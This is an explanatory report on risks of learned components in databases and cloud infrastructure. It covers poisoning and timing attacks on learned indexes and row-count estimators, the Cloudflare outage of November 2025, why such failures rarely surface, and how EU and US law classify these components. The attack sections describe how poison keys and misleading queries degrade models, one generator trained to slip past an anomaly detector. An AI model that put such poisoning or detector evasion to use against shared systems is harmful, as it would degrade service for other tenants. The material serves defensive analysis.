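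A database tenant sends ordinary queries and sees only their results and how long they took. The model's output, such as a predicted row count, stays inside the database, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can message the model and read its reply. This indirect access makes attacks harder to design, but also harder to spot, because each query is valid on its own.

### What learning adds

Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learned-Database Systems Security*, developed a framework for finding vulnerabilities that a database has because it uses machine learning and that a hand-written version of the same system would not have. They note that the difference between the two versions is often subtle. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, summarise the two root causes of these vulnerabilities.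 Fitting a model to past data lets information flow from the people who supplied the data to the people who use the model, and a model trained for good average performance can perform worse in the worst case than the rule it replaced.

Here is how the comparison works out for three components:

| Component | What the old rule's speed depends on | What the learned version's speed also depends on |
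|---|---|---|
| Query optimiser | The tables and statistics about them | Which queries people ran before, and how long they took |
| Index | How many keys there are | How the keys are spaced |
| Cache | Which items people requested recently | Patterns in older requests |

Schuster and colleagues demonstrated three attacks. In the first, a learned component leaked past queries. Suppose two analysts share a database whose optimiser retrains every night. One of them spends a day querying an unusual combination of tables because the company is secretly planning to buy a supplier. The next morning, the database has a much better query plan for that combination. If a similar query then runs surprisingly fast for the other analyst, that suggests someone has been asking about the supplier.

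In the second attack, users of a shared index timed their own lookups to learn how other users' keys were distributed. A learned index needs more small models and somewhat more time when keys are unevenly spaced, so the timing reveals information about everyone's keys. As with Spectre, every answer the system returns is still correct. The third attack made an index use up the server's memory and crash within seconds.

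### Keys that spoil the fit

A *poisoning* attack adds data chosen to make a model fit badly. Suppose an index holds the keys 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each key's position is a tenth of its value, so one straight line predicts every position. If an attacker adds 51, 52, 53 and 54, every key from 60 upwards moves up four positions, and the best single line is wrong by up to 1.64 positions. An index that must be accurate to within one position now needs two lines.

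*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) was the first study of poisoning attacks on learned indexes. Poison keys raised the error of a two-stage index up to 300-fold, and the error of some of the small models inside it up to 3,000-fold. Both figures are for squared error, not lookup time. A 300-fold increase in squared error means a typical prediction is about 17 times as far off, which adds only about four steps to a binary search.

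Studies that did measure time found much smaller effects. In *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures*, Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein (2022) poisoned two practical designs with 1,000 keys each. The PGM-index became at most 1.3 times as slow, and ALEX hardly changed.

The PGM-index works like the example above. It extends each straight line until some prediction would be off by more than a fixed cap, then starts another line. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) looked for keys that force the index to start new lines as often as possible. On 200 million evenly spread user IDs, the index needed only 663 lines. Adding 10% more keys, chosen for maximum harm, raised the number of lines to about 79,800. The index became 120 times as large, but lookups took only 1.22 times as long, the worst slowdown for this index in any of the tests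 on real data.

The 120-fold increase took the index from about 0.01 MB to 1.2 MB, still much smaller than the 15.6 MB that a traditional B-tree needed for the same keys. Across six real datasets, lookups in the poisoned index took 0.78 to 1.03 microseconds, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the B-tree. The attack therefore cancelled most of the learned index's advantage in speed but left much of its advantage in size. It also relied on the attacker knowing every legitimate key and being able to add tens of millions more before the database built the index.

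### Attacks on a running system

ALEX is more vulnerable once it is running, because it keeps adapting to new keys. When one part of the index becomes too slow, ALEX splits that part's range of key values in half, which is meant to split the keys as well. If the keys are bunched at one point, they all land in the same half, so ALEX splits again. The table that tracks the parts can double in size with each split.

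In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024) exhausted the memory of every server they tried, each with 64 to 384 GB, using between 423 and 692 insertions. In one run the index grew by 0.84 GB a second and filled 256 GB in about five minutes, so adding memory would only have delayed the crash.

In a rerun, Schuster and colleagues' version of the attack needed 1,024 keys on one dataset and 2,069 on another. On a third, it needed 63 million to fill the smallest server, and on the fourth, 200 million keys added only about 5 GB. An operator who tested only that dataset would have concluded that the index was safe.

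A different attack slows ALEX by making it retrain its models repeatedly. Yang and colleagues tested this attack on ALEX as published. When half the requests were insertions, ALEX handled requests 2.1 to 8.8 times more slowly. When a tenth were insertions, it became up to 12 times as slow, although the attacker sent no more than 2% of all requests. On two of the four datasets, ALEX ran out of memory before they could measure its speed.

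*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) compares attacks made before and after the learned index ALEX is built. Poisoning the initial keys slowed lookups by at most 3%. Adding keys in batches while the index ran made lookups take up to 2.8 times as long. That slowdown is smaller than the 12-fold one partly because Jue timed only the lookups between batches, not the insertions and the rebuilding they caused.

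Jue also found that keys drawn at random from the whole range often did as much lasting damage as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index's structure. So an attacker needs little skill, but it is also harder to call the slowdown an attack, because a company that moves its old records into a new database could cause a similar one by accident. Jue therefore recommends comparing any suspected attack with the insertion of ordinary keys.

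Learned row counts can also be attacked, and a tenant may not even need permission to add data. *PACE* (2024) describes poisoning an estimator that learns from past queries by sending it misleading ones. This made the estimates 178 times less accurate and the database ten times slower. PACE trains its query generator against a detector of unusual queries, so that the poisoning queries resemble the normal workload. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes small changes to the data and needs no access to the model. These slowdowns matter more than those of the PGM-index, because a wrong row count can lead the optimiser to choose an entirely different plan, while a wrong position only lengthens a short search.

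### Ordinary systems leak and clog too

Hand-written components have the same kinds of weakness. An LRU cache also leaks what other tenants requested recently. A hash table stores items in buckets and normally finds an item in one or two steps, but it slows down badly if all the items fall into the same bucket. Inserting 10,000 items into one bucket can take about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000. Yang and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind on the programming language Perl, a web proxy and an intrusion detector.

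This reply is fair, but it leaves out the defense that programmers later adopted. Many languages now mix a secret random number into the hash, so an attacker can't predict which items will share a bucket. A learned index has no such easy remedy, because its speed depends on the order and spacing of the keys, and scrambling them would destroy both.

The comparison also depends on what the learned component replaced. A B-tree's lookup time barely depends on which keys people insert, so replacing it with the learned index ALEX gives up some protection. Replacing LRU with a learned cache gives up less, because LRU already leaks information about requests. However, a learned model can reflect an old request until the operator retrains it without that data.

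A component that learns nothing from its users adds little risk of either kind. A tenant cannot poison LLVM's inlining network by compiling a program, because the network's weights stay fixed between releases. The risk is also small where one trusted organisation supplies all the data and runs all the queries. The risk is greatest where strangers can add data or queries, the component keeps learning from them, and a bad fit can use up a shared resource.

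Researchers measured all these slowdowns on their own test machines. But learned indexes are also in real use, including the PGM-index, the design that has held up best in these tests so far. According to Sato and colleagues, the open-source search engine Manticore Search uses the PGM-index, and the database Infinity uses structures based on it.

### Defences and what they cost

The most thorough defence is to train a separate model for each tenant. Schuster and colleagues conclude that leakage is inherent when several parties share a learned component, so a partial fix can only reduce it. Separation also limits the damage from poisoned data to the model of the tenant who sent it.

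Training a separate model for each tenant leaves each model with less data. If a query optimiser needs 2,000 past queries to learn from, a small customer who runs 50 a day would need 40 days to produce them. Until then, the customer would have to use the old optimiser or a model trained on somebody else's data. Separate models don't isolate the hardware. A tenant whose private index fills the server's memory still crashes the server for everyone on it, so each tenant also needs a memory limit.

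Operators can instead keep one model and limit how much any one tenant can influence it. If one tenant sends 60% of all queries, the operator could cap that tenant's queries at 5% of the training data. An honest tenant of that size would then get a model fitted mostly to other tenants' work. The cap could also be evaded by a dishonest tenant who opens a dozen accounts. Updating the model more slowly is another way to limit influence, but it delays the response to genuine changes in the workload.

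Changing how the component adapts can create new problems. Yang and colleagues tried a version of ALEX that expands a crowded part instead of dividing it, which prevents the runaway memory use. But each expansion also retrains a model that still won't fit the keys, and their attack made this version up to 1,641 times slower. That number is sometimes quoted for ALEX itself, whose worst measured slowdown was 12-fold. They also considered banning duplicate keys, which would remove a function that databases need, and dividing the keys into equal groups, which would require more complex, slower models.

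Filtering out the bad data is also difficult. Sato and colleagues proved that an attacker can do the greatest possible damage to a single line by placing keys right next to legitimate ones or in a run that touches them. An outlier filter would miss these keys. Adding the harmful keys in advance would leave an attacker nothing to gain by adding them later, but it would make the index large from the start.

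The PGM-index caps its error, which limits how long a lookup can take, but poison keys then make the index use more memory. A tighter cap makes the index less sensitive to poison, but only by making it bigger to begin with. For the user IDs, poison keys multiplied the number of lines by 120 with a cap of 128 positions and by 11.6 with a cap of 16, but the index with the tighter cap needed about 70,000 lines before any attack, compared with 663. The cap doesn't stop timing leaks either, since the attack on key distributions also works against the PGM-index.

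An operator can work out the damage from added keys in advance. Sato and colleagues give a method for calculating an upper limit on the number of lines that any set of added keys could force the index to use. For the user IDs, 10% more keys can never push the index past about 130,000 lines. These would take roughly 2 MB, so an operator who has room for the 15.6 MB B-tree can set aside the memory.

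## Failures on record

Failures in working systems are harder to interpret than attacks in a laboratory, because a learned component can be part of an outage without having made a bad decision. Take an autoscaler that predicts how many servers a website will need over the next hour. It can fail in three ways:

- **The model decides badly.** It predicts 100 servers, and the site needs 300.
- **The data or configuration around the model breaks.** A monitoring program starts reporting requests per minute instead of per second, so the model orders enough servers for sixty times the real traffic.
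- **The host system mishandles a failure.** The model returns no prediction, and the host reads the missing number as zero and shuts down every server.

Better training could prevent only the bad prediction. An auditor can find the unit error only by checking the inputs, and the shutdown only by deliberately turning the model off and watching what the host does.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

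Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages and filtering out attacks. One of its filters is a trained model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests that look automated. A file lists the model's *features*, the traits it bases its predictions on. In 2025 a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once so the model could keep up with new bots.

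Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, its engineers changed some database permissions to improve security and reliability. The query that built the file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database to look in. It previously had access to only one database, but the change also gave it access to a second, which held the underlying tables, so it returned duplicate rows.

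The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts at most 200. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size. Twice 60 is only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one. The newer proxy detected that the file was over the limit, but its code didn't handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The older proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away many human visitors. Websites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

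| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services back to an older proxy, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new files |
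| 14:30 | A correct file is in place worldwide, and core traffic is largely back to normal |
| 17:06 | All services are working |

(The text of the account puts the start at 11:20, not 11:28. A later Cloudflare post gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, roughly an hour less than these times imply.)

The engineers took two hours to find the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on where in the cluster the query ran. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the network, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. The engineers suspected an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, coincidentally went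 down too. Cloudflare's debugging tools also used so much processor time on the errors that they slowed other traffic.

From 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, a growing number of customers sent visitors directly to their own servers. The social network X did this at about 13:40 and became reachable again, but its network delay, measured from Tokyo, rose from 1.2 ms to 112 ms.

### What Cloudflare changed

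Cloudflare announced four remedies. It would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from customers, add more switches for turning features off across the network, stop error reports from using up resources, and review how every part of the proxy behaves when something goes wrong.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a fuller plan published a month later, adds staged releases for configuration changes. These had reached the whole network within seconds, although new software was already released in stages. According to the plan, customers would probably have been spared if the bot module had fallen back on default settings when it couldn't use the file, or if the proxy had let traffic through when the module failed.

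In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that this work was complete. Cloudflare now releases files like this one gradually, and the system reverses a release automatically if monitoring detects trouble. If the proxy can't read a new file, it keeps the old one, or lets traffic pass if there is no old one. These measures handle unreadable files well, but a readable file with wrong values would still load, and a gradual release would catch it only if someone monitored the bot scores as well as the errors.

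The switches have to work too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers used an existing switch to turn off an internal testing tool. Cloudflare (2025) reports that nobody had ever used the switch on this type of rule. Using it triggered an error that had been in the older proxy's code for years. For around 25 minutes, the error affected customers with about 28% of the company's web traffic. No model was involved, but an operator who first tries a learned component's off switch during an emergency runs the same risk.

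### How much the model had to do with it

The November outage happened because a data file was bad and the proxy handled it poorly. The bot classifier's decisions were not at fault. The classifier is a learned component inside infrastructure, since its decision rule comes from data and it runs in a network proxy. But it classifies visitors and doesn't allocate memory or processor time, so the outage provides little evidence about how well learned schedulers and caches make decisions.

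An ordinary configuration file could have caused the same kind of failure. The hosting company Clever Cloud (2026) describes an outage in August 2026 that began when one of its programs published a customer's domain name with a slash at the end. The load balancers, which pass requests to customers' applications, read the slash as the start of a search pattern and crashed. Each restarted process received the same entry and crashed again. The entry had gone to every public region at once, so applications were unreachable for up to 19 minutes. As at Cloudflare, one program published bad data, another crashed instead of rejecting it, and no staged release limited the damage.

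Still, the use of a model contributed indirectly. LRU has no data file to refresh, but Cloudflare rebuilt its file about 105,000 times a year. Even if only one rebuild in 100,000 went wrong, it could expect about one bad file a year. Cloudflare also sent the file everywhere at once because it needed to react quickly to new bots.

Engineers at Google described this kind of risk ten years earlier in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015). *Technical debt* is the future maintenance work that programmers take on when they choose a quick solution. The engineers argue that machine learning adds debt that is hard to see, because a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. Ordinary tools can trace dependencies between parts of a program, but similar tools for data are far less common, so an engineer who changes a data source may not know that a model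 relies on it.

Even an improvement to the data can do harm. Suppose a storage system's delay readings have always been 10% too high, and a model has learned to treat 110 ms as normal. If someone corrects the readings, a normal delay now appears as 100 ms, and the model classifies it as unusually fast. Cloudflare's permissions change was also an improvement, but it broke a query written on the assumption that only one database would be visible.

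Sculley and colleagues recommend automatically checking basic facts about a model's configuration, such as the "number of features used". Such a check would have stopped Cloudflare's file before it left the database. They also suggest comparing the distribution of a model's predictions with the distribution of actual outcomes. If a model usually classifies 30% of requests as bots and suddenly classifies all of them as bots, something is probably wrong even if nothing has crashed. This comparison could have caught the problem in the older proxy, which kept running with useless scores.

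*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages from almost 15 years of running one of Google's biggest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gives the figures from that study: 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. The study classified each outage on the two questions separately, so the groups may overlap. The model's share of failures could well be higher for a small network inside a cache, because a training pipeline has far more components.

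### Other operators' accounts

Few, if any, public accounts from 2025 and 2026 trace an outage to a decision by a learned scheduler, autoscaler, cache, query optimiser or traffic controller. The closest cases involve either a hand-written rule or one whose type is not reported.

CNCF's *The 3 AM Call* (2026), by two engineers at Adobe, describes a failure of a hand-written autoscaler. Traffic rose sharply at 06:00, and the autoscaler reacted at 06:05, after usage crossed a fixed threshold. The first new GPU machines were ready at 06:45, after the spike had ended. In the meantime, 15–20% of users' requests failed.

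The engineers then built a neural network that forecasts demand ten minutes ahead. In more than 500 hours of shadow runs, 85% of its forecasts were within 10% of actual demand. A separate hand-written check for sudden bursts caught nine of ten spikes and raised two false alarms. The article mentions a move to production but also lists questions to settle before production use, so it's unclear whether the network ever controlled live machines.

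The engineers say their design would have prevented the original incident, because in tests it predicted similar spikes 11 minutes early. Their own timeline makes this doubtful, since new machines took 40 minutes to arrive. Machines ordered at 05:49 would have arrived at 06:29, almost half an hour after the spike began. The design also keeps some capacity spare, which would have helped, but a fixed rule could also keep capacity spare.

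In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft's email service, United Airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, that companies are installing fixes faster, and that US officials believe this rush caused the disruptions. This differs from a failure of learned components, which headlines such as eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) might suggest. Microsoft blamed two bugs in its network software, and the aviation agency's outage came from a router. Hochstein's *Incidents in the news* lists nine incidents from that week and notes that only one, at the National Security Agency, was explicitly reported as linked to the fixes.

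Laboratory failures are much easier to find. Researchers have shown learned congestion controllers leaving links idle, learned indexes filling a server's memory, and LinnOS mispredicting slow storage requests. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports simulations of how common cloud faults affect autoscalers, and cautions that production traffic could vary more than the simulated traffic. These experiments show that a failure is possible but don't measure how often operators encounter it.

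Operators report failures less serious than outages, such as the slowdowns in Microsoft's SCOPE system and the automatically created indexes that its Azure SQL service had to remove. These are the best public evidence of automated choices going wrong in ordinary operation.

### Why so few cases come to light

Spare capacity can hide a bad decision. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, and a learned policy makes choices that waste 5% of that capacity. In the queueing model that Galileo uses, with capacity μ and arrivals λ, the average request takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds:

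| Requests per second | Full capacity | 5% wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 ms | 2.2 ms |
| 900 | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| 960 | 25 ms | No limit, as the queue keeps growing |

Nobody is likely to notice the policy's mistakes on the half-empty server. The same mistakes cause an outage on the busiest server, but the obvious explanation for the outage is that too many requests arrived.

A post-mortem, the written analysis of an outage, may well stop there. Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, groups most major cloud incidents under three headings: saturation (too much work for the available capacity), networking and security. These headings describe what broke and don't record whether the rule behind it was written or learned. An autoscaler that ordered too few servers would come under saturation in either case. In August 2026, for example, Palo Alto Networks (2026)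 blamed degraded service on "sporadic autoscaling failures", a phrase that could describe a fixed threshold or a trained forecaster.

Automated monitors often miss bad model outputs. Underwood (2021) writes in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public". *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that at Microsoft, people rather than monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Users can see a bad answer from a generative AI service, but they are a poor substitute for monitors on learned components inside infrastructure. Someone whose video takes an extra half-second to load, for example, can't tell that a cache evicted the wrong chunk.

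Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because they mainly collect reports of harm to people, often from the news. A hit rate two percentage points too low rarely causes harm that a journalist would report.

### Whether such failures are simply rare

The record may also be short because learned components seldom fail, which is plausible for large outages. Cloudflare's account of its November outage includes the faulty line of code, and a company willing to publish that would probably also say if a learned scheduler had brought down its network. Many learned components in production can choose only among options that the host system has already checked, as in Google's Borg, and their operators have the staff to test them carefully.

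However, there are so few large deployments that a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose ten of them have each run for three years without a major outage, giving 30 years of operation in total. By a standard statistical rule, if no failure occurs in *n* years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per year (with 95% confidence), or 10% here. The clean record would be consistent with each deployment causing a major outage once a decade. Even this assumes that operators would have disclosed every major outage.

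Rarity is a poor explanation for how few slowdowns are on record. The few operators that have measured slowdowns found many, as Microsoft did when it tested QO-Advisor. Learned components have most likely caused few major outages so far, but many slowdowns that operators tolerated, reversed or never noticed.

### Failures of hand-written rules

A fair assessment has to compare learned components with the rules they replace. Besides the idle processor cores and starved network connections mentioned earlier, Saxena and colleagues cite memory allocations that take up to 500 ms.

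The slow allocations involve *huge pages*. Linux usually allocates memory in 4-kilobyte pieces, but it can also provide a 2-megabyte huge page, which makes large programs faster. A huge page needs an unbroken stretch of free memory, so the kernel may have to move other data to make room. A 500 ms wait is ten times the 50 ms limit that Saxena and colleagues give as an example property for a learned memory manager.

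Cores can sit idle when a scheduler compares the average loads of groups of cores. Suppose one group of four cores has a single task, which the scheduler counts as a load of 8, and another group of four has eight tasks with a load of 1 each. The average load per core is 2 in both groups, so the scheduler moves nothing, even though three cores in the first group are idle and four tasks in the second are waiting.

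These bad decisions came from the rules themselves, not from faults in the data around them. But the longer list of faults in hand-written rules doesn't show that learned ones are safer. Hand-written rules have run on far more machines for decades, so they have had many more chances to fail. Anyone can also read Linux's code and run it under awkward conditions, but outsiders can't do that with the learned components inside Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so similar faults there could go unreported for years.

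## Whether the law counts these components as AI

An AI law could require operators to document such faults only if it treats the components as AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the obvious one to check because it covers AI systems in every industry, not only the largest models.

### Seven elements, three components

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements. The table applies them to a regression model that predicts how long a job will run, a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, and a cache rule that a language model wrote and engineers then froze.

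| Element | Job-length regression | Trained scheduler | Frozen cache rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment (optional) | If it retrains in use | If it keeps learning | No |
| Has an objective | Small prediction error | High reward | High hit rate |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes, from past jobs | Yes, from trial and error | Only during the search |
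| Produces predictions, decisions or similar | Prediction | Decision | Decision |
| Can influence a physical or virtual environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only real doubt is whether the frozen rule infers anything, because in use it does fixed arithmetic on access counts and sizes. But the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase when someone builds the system, and an element of the definition present in that phase doesn't have to persist in use. The Act's introductory text excludes rules "defined solely by natural persons", but that doesn't cover a rule written by a language model.

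An operator could reply that the search was the AI system and the rule is only its product. The guidelines don't address that argument. On the Commission's reading, the same 20 lines of code are AI if a language model wrote them but not if a programmer did, even though they would evict the same items either way. This distinction is odd but makes some sense, because a search can select code with faults that nobody intended, such as the false memory declarations in the Vulcan experiments.

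### Learned shortcuts for optimisation

Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines then exclude several kinds of software from the definition. LRU is one of them, as a "classical heuristic", and so is any predictor that a basic statistical rule could match. One of the Commission's examples of such a predictor is a customer-support program that predicts the mean time to resolve a request. A job-length model that returned the average length of past jobs would be much the same.

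The exclusion that matters most here covers machine learning that speeds up or approximates established optimisation methods by supplying "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies". The Commission gives the example of a model that predicts traffic for a communications satellite and helps divide power and bandwidth among the satellite's transponders, the units that relay signals. Much of cloud scheduling would fit the same description, with servers in place of transponders.

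The guidelines offer three tests for such systems, and all three work badly for infrastructure.

- **Long-established use.** The Commission suggests that many years of use may indicate that a system does no more than basic data processing. Perceptron branch predictors, proposed in 2001, might pass. Google's scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve wouldn't. By this test a component could stop being AI simply by getting older.
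- **Similar performance.** The satellite model performs about as well as established methods. Operators seldom install a learned component for that, so the better it works, the weaker its claim to exclusion. The answer also depends on the measure, since the learned rule in the storage server example was close to the old one on average but not in the tail.
- **Adjustments aimed only at computational performance.** The Commission contrasts these with adjusting a decision-making model "in an intelligent way". A cache exists to improve computational performance, and a learned one does so by changing how it decides. YouTube's cache network does both whenever it learns from viewers' requests.

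The job-length regression most likely falls outside the definition if it only supplies a number to an established ranking rule. On similar grounds, the Commission excludes models that estimate parameters for established physics simulations. The trained scheduler is harder to exclude because it replaces the old method instead of speeding it up, and the guidelines list reinforcement learning among AI techniques. The frozen cache rule could fall inside or outside the definition. It runs like a classical heuristic, but recorded workloads determined which candidate rule was chosen, and the Commission distinguishes classical heuristics from "data-driven learning".

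*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, criticises the first published version of the guidelines. ICCL calls the argument for excluding systems because of their long use "bizarre" and objects equally to excluding a system because of its performance. The Act's introductory text treats learning, reasoning or modelling as going beyond basic data processing, and ICCL argues that any one of them is enough. It therefore finds it contradictory that the Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer but still calls them basic data processing. The formal version of July 2025 kept the disputed passages.

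Based on the text, these objections seem right to me. But ICCL mainly worries that developers might think logistic regression, a simple statistical method, is exempt even when it helps decide who receives public benefits. A cache uses the same method only to decide which file to drop.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition. Counting as AI has limited consequences, because the European Commission also notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no regulatory requirements under the Act. If a scheduler did count as AI, its operator would have to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. Duties that resemble an audit, such as risk management, apply only to high-risk systems.

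### Safety components of digital infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists AI used as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. This infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres and content delivery networks, which run most of the learned components known to be in production.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A safety component is now one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Two new paragraphs refine this:

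- Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of such things as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation.
- Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The exclusion and its exception apply to critical infrastructure as well as to regulated products, such as machinery and lifts. Both paragraphs are in an article that begins with those products, but Article 6(1a) opens with "For the purposes of this Regulation", so its scope is wider.

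Suppose a cloud provider's learned scheduler divides processor time between a video game and an ambulance dispatch service. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves a system's intended purpose to the provider, and here that purpose is efficiency, so the scheduler has no safety function. But if it gives the dispatch service too little processor time, ambulances arrive late. On the plain words of Article 6(1b), the scheduler could then be a safety component, even though the provider may not know what its customers run.

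The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before the amendments became law, support the opposite conclusion. They require a component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that optimise a network or predict its load don't, which would exclude the learned traffic engineering described earlier. The draft also treats a system that merely affects the availability of a service as not inherently responsible for harm, which would probably exclude the dispatch scheduler. The binding text is broader on this point, and the final guidelines should explain how they fit with it. The Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

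The draft is also inconsistent. It excludes a traffic-analysis system partly because "traffic systems can function without it", yet it includes a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges, which it describes as an additional safeguard that isn't needed to manage the bridge. Whether a host system could run without a component therefore doesn't determine whether the draft includes that component.

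Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a redundant system could prevent the harm, so an operator might cite its fallback to argue that a learned component isn't high-risk. That argument is weak if nobody has rehearsed switching to the fallback.

Even a clear safety component is high-risk only if its user is a *critical entity*, an organisation that a member state has designated under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system is not high-risk when an undesignated company uses it. Critical entities don't have to tell suppliers their status, so a company selling a learned component may not know which customers' use would make it high-risk.

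The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the duties on Annex III systems, instead of August 2026. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption fits learned components poorly, because a scheduler that retrains every night could behave quite differently after a year even if its design stayed the same.

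Lawmakers may still widen the category. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission, in a May 2026 review, noted proposals to include systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. That would cover many schedulers and traffic controllers. The Commission concluded that it was too early to amend the list.

### Size thresholds and inventories in the United States

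These components are simply too small to fall under American state laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Aurora, the learned congestion controller, has roughly 1,500 weights. At about six operations per weight for each example, training it on a billion decisions would take around 10¹³ operations, or one ten-trillionth of the threshold.

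New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large frontier developers. The incidents they cover are catastrophic risks and losses of control over a frontier model, so a cache with a poor hit rate doesn't count. If a frontier model writes a rule for someone else's cache, the developer's duties cover the model but not the rule. Google, for example, has duties under such laws for models like Gemini but not for Borg.

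The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies, but not private cloud operators, to inventory their own uses of AI. It exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so an agency that rents a cloud database could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to list the database's learned scheduler.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines AI much more broadly, as machine-based systems that generate predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives. It doesn't separately require inference, so even LRU arguably qualifies. But the framework is voluntary, so operators can choose whether to apply it to a learned scheduler.

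### Should the law leave them out?

The AI Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and evicting a video from a cache rarely affects any of these. The Vulcan experiments produced 32 cache rules, and if these were treated as high-risk, preparing a full compliance file for each would probably take far longer than the searches did. Lawmakers had already found the Act's compliance burden "heavier than expected" when they passed the European Parliament and Council regulation. Many host systems also limit the effects of errors even without a law requiring it, by filtering out invalid options or falling back on an older rule.

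Outsiders have to take most of those checks on trust. A provider that claims one of the Act's exemptions for a listed high-risk use must document its reasoning and register the system, but an operator that decides its scheduler isn't AI, or isn't a safety component, doesn't have to file anything under that rule. The workload can also change after the operator decides. A cloud region that mainly hosted games last year may host a hospital's records this year, with the same scheduler.

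Existing engineering checks are a good reason to exempt LLVM's inlining network from high-risk duties, since a program's meaning stays the same whether or not the network inlines a call. They are a weaker reason where nobody has tested what happens when the component fails. Legal duties should depend on the consequences of failure, not on the age of the technique or how closely its performance matches the old rule's. Article 6(1b) comes closest to this, but it covers only health and safety, not purely economic damage.

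### Laws that start from the outage

Other laws apply whether or not a component counts as AI. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers events that compromise the availability of a service, whatever their cause. An affected operator must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally deliver a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification.

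An implementing regulation from 2024 defines which incidents at cloud services and content delivery networks are significant enough that the operator must report them. An incident qualifies if, for example, the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if its availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. So a cloud operator has to report an outage that cuts off 6% of its EU users for 70 minutes, whether the cause was a learned autoscaler, a fixed threshold or a bad configuration file. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 would probably have met this test.

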